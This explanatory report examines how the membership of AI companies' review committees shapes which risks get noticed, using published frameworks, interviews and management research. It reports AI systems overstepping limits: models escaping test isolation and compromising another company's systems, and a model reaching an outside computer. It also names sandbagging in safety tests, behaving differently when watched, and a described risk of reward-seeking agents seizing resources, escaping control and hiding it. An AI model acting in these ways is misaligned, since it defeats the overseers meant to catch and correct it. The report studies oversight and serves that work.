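# How the membership of internal review committees shapes which AI risks get noticed

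## What do these committees do, and what counts as noticing a risk?

Companies that build advanced AI systems rely on internal committees to judge whether a model is safe enough to train, use in-house or release. A review committee here means any standing group inside a company, including a board committee, that judges the risks of an AI system and then advises or decides on the system. Its members may be researchers, lawyers, product managers, compliance officers, company directors or outside academics. A committee's composition means its members' professions, rank, independence from the company and stake in the product.

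Suppose two such committees receive the same test results. The results show that the model reached a computer outside the network set aside for a test of its hacking ability, and that it sometimes gives out a private person's home address. One committee consists of lawyers and product managers. The other consists of security researchers and alignment researchers, who study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. We can only guess what each committee would flag. The lawyers might focus on the address and the researchers on the outside computer, but a lawyer might also ask whose computer it was, and a researcher might dismiss the address as a known defect that another team will fix. Whether the two committees would flag the same things matters most for new dangers, because no routine check exists that would catch them regardless of who is on the committee.

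### Four kinds of committee

The working-level safety group works most closely with the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models' most dangerous abilities, describes how one such group works. Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results, along with any observations they think noteworthy, to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts. If the model is over the threshold, the group also reads a report on the planned safeguards and recommends release, more testing or different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group.

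Those rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such groups may also come to see more of a model's training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

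A product or legal launch review is further removed from the tests and usually relies on paperwork about a planned release. Companies seldom publish how they run these reviews. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners in several industries and found eight organisations with a review board for algorithms. The only board at a technology company had to include at least one member with a technical background and one with a "sociotechnical" background. Its members read documentation during the release process but had no decision-making power. At the two finance boards, by contrast, model risk officers reviewed every model, scrutinised riskier ones more closely, and approved systems by consensus. Five of the eight boards could stop a project.

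An advisory ethics board gives leadership a view on principles, controversial projects or long-term dangers. It may sit inside or outside the company. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat the board's membership and the force of its decisions as separate design choices. This is useful because a board with distinguished members can still be powerless. Insiders hear more of what goes on but can be dismissed by management, while outsiders are freer to object but depend on what the company tells them. If the company ignores an advisory board, its members can do little more than publish their disagreement or resign.

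The committee of the board of directors comes last. It has the most formal power and usually the least contact with raw results. Several people have already decided which parts of a result to pass on before it reaches the directors. Under OpenAI's framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Not every company has had an equivalent committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores published safety policies, gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, only partial credit on this point. The December 2025 evaluation found that Anthropic's directors received reports on capabilities and safeguards but had no designated risk committee.

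### New dangers and familiar ones

A familiar liability category is a kind of harm for which courts, regulators or the press already hold companies to account. Examples include privacy breaches and discrimination, as when a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because of their race. These categories cover real harm to people, and a committee that catches it is doing its job, even if its motive is to avoid a lawsuit.

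A novel catastrophic risk is a possible harm of very large scale that has no precedent, settled test or legal category. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One example of a novel catastrophic risk is a model that breaks into many well-defended computer systems by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in this way, and classified it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold. Another example is a model that speeds up AI research until human checks can no longer keep pace. OpenAI would classify a model as Critical if it enabled a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

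Risks can move from one kind to the other. Both of these dangers now have at least provisional tests, and lawmakers have started to write them into law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also gives lawyers a definition of "loss of control" that they previously lacked, which includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked catastrophic risks in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, but "harmful manipulation" appeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework* a year later.

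Some events are both new and familiar risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls isolating them during a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was new behaviour for an AI system, but it was also an ordinary computer intrusion. A lawyer may therefore stop a new danger because it involves an intrusion. That is still useful, but the remedy may then address only the intrusion. The company might notify the victim and fix the vulnerability without anyone asking why the model exploited it.

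### Noticing, step by step

"The committee noticed the risk" can refer to any of several steps. Someone has to receive a signal and recognise it as a danger, someone has to assign the danger to a category, someone has to raise it, and someone with power has to act. Who sits on the committee can affect each step, though in different ways.

**A signal reaches someone.** OpenAI lists the channels through which it may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Committee members add to this mainly by knowing what to ask for. A biologist may request a laboratory study that would not occur to a product manager. But most of what a committee sees depends on the people outside it who design and run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded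 its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a change to such a team can affect what a committee learns even if the committee's membership stays the same.

Safety tests can also fail to produce a warning sign. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real conditions, as a problem that needs more research. In other cases, management leaves the committee out. Schuett and colleagues discuss the case of Axon, a police equipment maker that announced plans in 2022 for drones carrying tasers without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Choosing good members doesn't help if the committee never receives the signal. For example, if the report leaves out the stray network connection, the committee will pass the model whether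 its members are alignment researchers or lawyers.

**Someone recognises a danger.** Professional training most obviously matters at this stage. One reader can see a fault in the test equipment where another, reading the same line in a log, sees an escape. Recognition by one member may not be enough. If only the security researcher understands the log, the others have to decide whether to trust a judgement they cannot check.

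**The danger gets a category**, which determines which rules apply. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI tracked a danger closely only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or irreversible. The "net new" criterion draws attention to unfamiliar dangers, but the "measurable" criterion draws it away from the least familiar ones, because nobody has built good tests for them. OpenAI put a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, for instance, in a second tier for further research. The Safety Advisory Group applies these categories, approves the threat models behind them (accounts of how a harm could come about) and settles doubtful cases about which models the rules cover. Lawyers also influence the categories, because OpenAI's legal department oversees updates under the 2026 framework, including which ones are needed.

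**Someone voices it.** Rank, independence and stake probably matter more here than expertise. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with ethics workers at technology companies, found that employees put their promotions at risk when an ethical concern threatened a launch date. Some interviewees hesitated to let the researchers record them. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute in which they have an obvious interest. Still, people who are unsure what they may say will say less, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Group habits can have the same effect, as when members discuss only what they all already know or keep quiet to preserve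 agreement.

**Someone acts.** *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had little authority over products and got changes made mainly by presenting a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. They found speculative harms hard to get across. This is directly relevant to novel catastrophic risks, which are speculative until they happen, although the interviewees worked on AI ethics in general rather than on catastrophe. Companies do sometimes act on safety grounds at real cost. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

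### Judging a committee

A committee misses a risk when it fails to flag a real danger, and raises a false alarm when it flags one that isn't real. Critics naturally look for misses, but the number of misses is a poor measure on its own because any committee can reduce it to zero by objecting to everything.

If two of 100 proposed releases are dangerous, a committee that blocks all 100 catches both but raises 98 false alarms. A more selective committee that blocks ten, including the two dangerous ones, also catches both but raises only eight false alarms. Recall, the share of real dangers that a committee flags, is 100% for both committees. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 2% for the first and 20% for the second. OpenAI asks for both high precision and high recall from its tests of dangerous abilities, and the same measures apply to the people who read the results. False alarms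 delay useful products and lead managers to discount the next warning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is instructed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Outside such an example, nobody knows the true number of dangerous releases, because when a company shelves a model, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. The people Hadley and colleagues interviewed struggled to say what success would look like for their boards. Several counted reviews or approvals, one finance board used the absence of public failures, and one interviewee suggested not being sued. These measures detect misses in familiar categories, where a mistake leads to a complaint or a headline, but provide almost no information about a catastrophe that has not happened yet. A committee that learns from them can get better at avoiding liability without getting better at spotting unfamiliar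 dangers.

The evidence on composition is therefore indirect. Researchers have run experiments on how groups share information and have studied expert panels and company boards. Historians can examine earlier committees that had to judge unprecedented dangers. Evidence about AI companies themselves comes from published rules, interviews, press reports and the accounts of former staff. The rules show a committee's formal powers, and interviews depend on who agrees to talk. Comparing companies is also difficult because one that puts safety researchers on its committee probably also pays for more safety testing, so its committee would catch more even if composition made no difference. A direct experiment would give committees with different members the same test results, including some planted real dangers and harmless oddities, and count the misses and false alarms. No AI company appears to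 have published such an experiment.

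## Who sits on the review committees of the leading AI companies?

AI companies usually name the directors and trustees at the top of their review systems, but seldom the employees who read the test results. The table covers six companies. It includes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which does not review models but chooses some of the directors who oversee the people who do. The last column gives the date of the information. Older rows may be out of date because people leave and companies rewrite their rules.

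| Company | Body | Known members | Independence | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, machine-learning professor (chair); Paul Christiano, alignment researcher; Adam D'Angelo, technology chief executive; Paul Nakasone, retired general; Nicole Seligman, lawyer | Directors of the controlling nonprofit, none of them employees | Can require safeguards and delay or halt a release | 2024 to September 2026 |
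| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | No published names | Company leaders whom the chief executive or a designate appoints | Recommends | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees from global health, foreign policy and law | No financial stake | Appoints directors | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Dario Amodei; Jared Kaplan | Both co-founders | Decide whether safeguards are sufficient | October 2024 |
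| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King (co-chairs) | Executives | Reviews projects against company principles | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg (leader) | Led by a co-founder | Recommends safety measures | April 2025 |
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | No names in the framework | Executives | Decide on deployment | February 2025 |
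| Meta | A "leadership team" | No names in the framework | Executives | Approves models or asks for more work | February 2025 |
| xAI | "Risk owners" | No names in the framework | Employees | Manage the risks assigned to them | August 2025 |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 with four directors (OpenAI, 2024): Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman, whose own products the committee would judge. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Nakasone joined in June and Kolter in August. OpenAI described Kolter's research as mostly about AI safety, alignment and the robustness of machine-learning systems.

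By September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer on the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as an independent oversight committee of the board with four members. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo was the co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website. Nakasone had led US Cyber Command before retiring from the Army, and Seligman had been general counsel of Sony.

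The change made the committee more independent but probably less knowledgeable about OpenAI's own models. Altman had an obvious interest in releasing products, and the employees answered to him, but those employees could have explained a strange test result on the spot. The new committee relied on company leaders to brief it on the safety tests for major releases, although OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. Judging by their credentials, the four members together knew a lot about hacking, but only Kolter had made a career of studying how machine-learning systems fail.

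D'Angelo has some history of independence. According to Inside Philanthropy, he is the only director still in place from the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. A single job title is also a poor guide to what a member can recognise. The label "chief executive" understates D'Angelo's technical background, since he was once Facebook's chief technology officer.

The committee's remit is wide. In an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter listed agents that leak data by accident, the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), help with biological weapons and harm to users' mental health. He also singled out problems that have "no real analogues in traditional security". The same few people therefore have to divide their time between novel catastrophic risks and harms that already lead to lawsuits.

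### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The deal could not go ahead until it satisfied the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee was central to their terms, which kept it with the Foundation and barred its chair, Kolter, from sitting on the company's board as a voting director. He may attend that board's meetings as an observer and see the safety information it receives.

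The terms also strengthened the committee's formal powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, reviewed the agreements nearly a year later and reported that the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, even by halting a release. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

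It is unclear which decisions that approval right covers. When Not For Private Gain wrote, OpenAI had not published the contract or explained what counts as "safety and security". The term surely covers releasing a dangerous model, but it may not cover a decision to train a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, so it has real power over releases at least.

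OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Three of the safety committee's four members therefore helped to run the business they were reviewing. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Judging by the announcements, neither man joined the safety committee, but the full board shares authority over launches with the committee.

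The critics' more practical complaint is about staff. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When asked in court whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, Taylor replied that it was a grantmaking organisation and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". Without staff, a director who suspects a problem has to ask the company to investigate itself. OpenAI may provide support that it has not made public, but it is up to the company to show this, because outsiders cannot see its support agreement with the Foundation.

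### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on model testing for the US government. He remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

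Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. This matches OpenAI's promise that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that OpenAI had not yet chosen that director.

The appointment probably brought the committee to five members, though the Foundation's announcement named only Christiano and Kolter. Inside Philanthropy also places D'Angelo on the committee. O'Brien counted four members in November 2025, including Nakasone. Seligman was on the September 2024 list and was still listed as a Foundation director on OpenAI's structure page. If all of them have stayed, two of the five now sit only on the Foundation's board, compared with one of four before, and two have spent their careers on machine-learning research.

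Christiano's views on catastrophic risk are unusually explicit for a director. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk that rapidly improving AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within the next year and 15% within the next three. He called these subjective beliefs that were not based on a precise model. Together, the estimates imply that the risk is growing, because if the first year passes safely, the next two carry a combined risk of about 11.5%, or roughly 6% each.

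Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that can do AI research without people. OpenAI has predicted it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. These systems would then build better AI researchers, which would build even better ones. He finds the evidence very uncertain but thinks this loop might overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of making new discoveries. Six months of such research could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented nearly a decade ago.

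The other half of the argument is that developers train AI agents by rewarding success, and an agent that learns to pursue reward above all might gain by seizing resources, escaping control and hiding what it did. Christiano sees recent incidents as evidence that this is more than a theoretical possibility. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

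A director who believes in this new catastrophic risk will probably ask for evidence that a lawyer or a general would not think to request, and may also raise more false alarms. For example, the director might ask whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched. The Foundation seems to have wanted someone like this, since it praised people willing to "challenge prevailing assumptions".

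Christiano's numbers are his own, not the committee's. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can check from outside. He also wrote that the other members take these dangers seriously, which is some evidence that the committee had noticed the dangers before he joined. By December 2026 he had served for only about three months.

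### The Safety Advisory Group

Below the directors, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes it as a "cross-functional" group of company leaders, meaning they come from different departments. The framework calls for a diversity of perspectives but reserves no seat for any profession, so a group with no alignment researchers could comply.

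How OpenAI's group makes decisions matters at least as much as who belongs to it. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the published rules do not require a majority. The chair's role is supposed to rotate, and OpenAI's leadership chooses each new chair. Someone lower down with an unusual worry therefore has to persuade the chair and then the chief executive, who can reject the group's recommendation. That person has no vote that could overrule either of them.

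The framework has some protections against the advisers being too narrow a group. They may ask an independent expert, such as a biologist who knows little about AI, for an opinion on the evidence. The company must document the reports the advisers receive, their decision and their reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive material, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the rules. These measures let people outside the group correct it if they know what to ask and feel safe asking.

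Leadership's control over appointments also has advantages, since a chief executive can choose people who understand the models, replace members who miss obvious problems and reappoint those with useful experience. But with one-year terms, the chief executive can remove a member who objects too often by choosing somebody else the following year, without having to dismiss them. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

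These membership rules were still part of OpenAI's system well into 2026. In its legal compliance framework of May 2026, OpenAI referred readers to them for who decides on a release, and it still relied on the Preparedness Framework when it classified Astra that September. The rewrite that eWeek reported could change who sits on the group or what it may do.

Having two frameworks also affects how firmly the group's role is protected. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for judging threat models, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the legal compliance framework does not. If OpenAI bypassed the group on a danger threshold, it might therefore break its own policy without breaking the compliance framework, which is the one California can penalise it for breaking. The compliance framework does mention the group's recommendations as one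 basis for accepting a risk.

The group's members can propose changes to the compliance framework, as can the general counsel, the chief compliance officer, the chief information security officer, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and other executives. This spreads the right to raise a concern across several professions, although the legal department runs the process. The Safety and Security Committee sees material changes. For European purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whom the framework does not name, oversee systemic risk, the European Union's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

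### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Much of the evidence on catastrophic risks came from OpenAI's Preparedness team. At the end of July 2026, according to the *Financial Times* report that Constantin summarised, OpenAI split the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and hacking. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

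OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin added OpenAI's response a day after publishing and acknowledged the mistake of not seeking comment first.

In both accounts, specialists lead the work on separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still connects those specialists. Such a team could matter for an unfamiliar danger, which may not fall within any one specialist's area. A model that uses its hacking skills to avoid being switched off, for example, poses both a cybersecurity problem and a control problem. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had a full view of the dangers. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does, but one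 executive with many duties is a weaker safeguard than a team whose only job is to look across categories.

OpenAI has also sought help from people outside its permanent staff. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from four outside research organisations in November 2026. These people may supply evidence that an internal committee lacks, but they do not sit on the committees that make the decisions.

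### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic does not need the trustees' approval to release a model.

The Trust had five trustees when Anthropic described it in September 2023. Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl ran global health organisations, Jason Matheny headed the research institute RAND, Zach Robinson was interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US, and the fifth was Christiano. Christiano left in April 2024, a few months after Matheny, to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He has served on oversight bodies at two competing companies, which suggests that few people have both technical knowledge of alignment and the standing to oversee a large company.

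Later trustees came from other fields. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a foreign policy institute, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court, followed in January 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trustees' appointments to the company's board include Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

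This gives the trustees indirect influence over which dangers the company notices. A foreign policy expert on the Trust might favour directors who worry about an arms race, and those directors might press management about it. But the expert does not see a model's test results as part of an approval process and cannot block the model's release.

The people who did review models were much closer to the technology. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, staff compiled reports on what a model could do and how well the safeguards worked. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer then decided whether the model could go ahead, and shared the decision with the board and the Trust. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took over as responsible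 scaling officer in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish.

Amodei and Kaplan understood the models far better than most outside directors could, but as founders with shares in the company, they also had more to lose from a delay. After September 2024, the members of OpenAI's committee were further removed from the product and knew less about it. Neither arrangement is clearly better for spotting a new danger. A founder may recognise the danger sooner and still find reasons to continue, while an independent director may be willing to stop a release but never understand why it should be stopped.

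### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind had a separate committee for unfamiliar dangers. In its April 2025 account of how it was preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), the company described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checked research and products against Google's AI principles. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior executive for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council analysed extreme risks and recommended safety measures. Its leader was Shane Legg, a co-founder who has written about advanced AI for many years.

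The separation means somebody has to think about extreme risks even when an ordinary product review is full of privacy and fairness problems. It could also let members of the general council assume that such risks are somebody else's job. The effect depends largely on how the two councils share information, and the account has no detail on this beyond a statement that they worked closely together. It gives the leaders' names but not the other members', so outsiders cannot tell whether Legg's council consisted only of alignment researchers or also included lawyers and product managers.

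The other three companies named offices or roles but not the people who held them. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the results of risk assessments went to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or to their delegates, for a decision. Microsoft and OpenAI had also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before Microsoft used them. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a "leadership team" could approve a model, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards. A group of reviewers from several disciplines could advise the team.

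xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, described no committee at all in its August 2025 framework. It planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. This avoids the problem of a committee in which everybody waits for somebody else to speak, but a danger has to be on the list before it can have an owner.

These descriptions show that senior people make the decisions, but very little else about them. An executive might have trained as a security engineer or a tax lawyer. A delegate might be an expert with time to read the evidence or a busy manager who relies on a summary. Even a complete list of job titles would not show which members attended a particular review.

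### What the companies keep private

The largest gap in public information about members is at the working level, where staff first decide whether a test result deserves attention. OpenAI has published the rules for appointing members of its Safety Advisory Group, but not their names. Korbak and colleagues addressed their October 2026 letter to that group, the Safety and Security Committee and another oversight body called the Mission Advisory Council, but did not say who was on the council. There are some good reasons for anonymity, since named reviewers might attract harassment, lobbying or attempts to steal the company's secrets. A company could still publish how many members came from each profession.

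The committees' decisions are as hard to find out as their members' names. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee's two formal requests to delay releases became public six months later only because Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. His testimony did not establish which models the requests concerned or what had worried the committee.

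Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority and to say when the committee has used that authority. The resolution might show whether one member can force a delay or whether it takes a majority. At present, if Christiano wanted to delay a model and the other four members overruled him, the public would see only an ordinary release.

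## Do reviewers mainly see the risks their own profession deals with?

A list of committee members' job titles is useful only if people's professions predict what they will notice. The evidence that they do is mixed, though many people assume that lawyers will find privacy problems and security researchers will find intrusions. Management researchers use the term "selective perception" for the tendency to notice the problems that one's own training and job deal with when a situation contains several kinds. Some of the best evidence concerns what people overlook.

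### The steel company case

In the classic test, published in 1958, Dearborn and Simon gave 23 middle managers a long description of a steel company's operations and asked each to name the problem that a new company president should deal with first. *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter on this bias in the decision-making guide Decide and Conquer, reports that 83% of the six sales managers put sales first, compared with 29% of the other 17, of whom five worked in production, four in accounting and eight in other jobs.

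Those percentages represent five of the six sales managers and five of the other 17 managers. If the ten votes for sales had been spread at random among the 23 managers, at least five would have come from sales managers about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result is fragile, because the figure would have been about 13% if one fewer sales manager had chosen sales.

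The managers also had to choose what came first, so their answers show their priorities, which may differ from what they noticed. A sales manager could have seen trouble in the steelworks and judged it less urgent. Similarly, a lawyer who ranks a privacy breach first may have seen the strange network connection further down the page. The sales managers may even have been right that poor sales were the company's worst problem.

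### What the retests found

Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, tested the idea again with more detailed measures. Walsh recorded managers' entire work histories and their belief structures, the sets of ideas they used to make sense of a business. The managers then worked on a decision with no clear structure. They "did not emerge as simple-minded information processors", contrary to what many scholars had come to believe after the 1958 study.

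Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in the field study *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, looked at which changes top executives noticed outside their organisations. The departments the executives had worked in made no difference to which changes they noticed. This may be partly because top executives hear about other departments' problems every week, whatever their own background.

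Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both the 1958 study and Walsh's to find out why their results differed. They concluded that the procedures were responsible, because managers noticed a broader range of problems when researchers encouraged them to identify more. Walsh's theory predicted that belief structures would explain the link between experience and perception, but they did not. The links they found were mostly negative. Experience in an area tended to go with noticing some kinds of problems less, which they called "selective imperception".

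If the same is true of AI reviewers, a product manager's background might not so much help them notice product problems as make them miss other kinds, such as a model that behaves differently when it is being watched. New members would then help mainly by having different blind spots. The wording of the question would also matter. A committee that asks only whether a model has crossed a defined threshold repeats the narrow exercise of 1958, and it might learn more from the same members by asking each of them for every oddity they can find. The results come from managers thinking about business problems, though, so applying them to AI safety tests involves some guesswork.

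All four studies examine whether managers with different backgrounds see different things, not whether what they see is accurate. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, found very little research on accuracy. In one study they reviewed, 102 managers from 22 firms described how uncertain their markets were. Their answers correlated between −0.29 and +0.07 with measures of how much those markets fluctuated, so they were almost useless as a guide to the measured fluctuations. A study of 51 division heads had similar results.

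Starbuck and Mezias attribute some of this to the questionnaires, which often use vague words. Someone from an industry that normally grows by 3% a year may call 10% growth "dynamic", while someone used to 30% may call it "static". They also describe an older review of research on how people see their own firms, which found that perceptions varied with rank as well as job, and that senior people generally had a more favourable view. This is a reason to be cautious about review committees made up entirely of company leaders, even if they come from many departments.

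### Who names which AI harms?

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI risks that developers and researchers write about. For developers, the team found 37,401 mentions of risks in model cards, the documents published with a model to describe its uses and limits. For researchers, they used the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. They compared both with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports of AI systems that failed or caused harm. A language model did most of the sorting into categories, and the team checked samples by hand.

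Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and the system's own failures and limitations (37%). These categories accounted for 27% and 24% of the recorded incidents. The table compares the two professions and the incidents on the other five categories.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
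| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The developers' list roughly matches what selective perception would predict. They build and test models, and they wrote about details such as a model's trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). Researchers wrote far more about inequality, the environment and the concentration of power. Both groups gave malicious use a smaller share of their attention than its share of incidents. This was especially true of fraud and scams, which depend on what people decide to do with a model.

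But the two groups were also writing different kinds of documents. An academic framework usually tries to cover AI as a whole, while a model card describes one model, and somebody who publishes a small speech classifier has little reason to discuss the concentration of power. If the developers had written the frameworks and the researchers the cards, the percentages might have been much the same. Developers also seem to copy from one another, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and the percentages include the copies.

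The categories most relevant to novel catastrophic risks are very small. AI systems that pursue their own goals and systems whose workings people can't interpret each made up less than 1% of developers' mentions and less than 1% of incidents. Researchers gave these subjects slightly more attention, at 2.6%. Judged by the incidents alone, both groups were right to say little about them, but the database includes only harms that have already happened and reached the news, so an unprecedented catastrophe wouldn't appear in it until it occurred. Although the database can show that both professions underrated fraud, it can't show which is better at anticipating something new.

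People outside both professions name other harms. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) describes earlier work by Mun and colleagues, who found that lay people could think of many harms specific to a given use of AI, and that these complemented the harms experts had defined. Other research it cites suggests that demographic background and past experience of discrimination can affect how sensitive people are to possible harms from AI. Two lawyers on the same committee may therefore notice different harms, which a table of professions would not show.

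The harms people name also depend on whose position they consider. In *ECHO* (2025), participants linked different kinds of bias in a hiring system to the harms that might follow. When the bias concerned who was represented in the data, the most common harm was a lost opportunity for an individual applicant (58%) and stereotyping for applicants as a group (47%). A committee could use this technique with its existing members, considering one at a time the people a model might affect. The harms in these results all have familiar names, so it is unclear whether the technique would also reveal dangers that nobody has named yet.

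### What Stanford's panel raised

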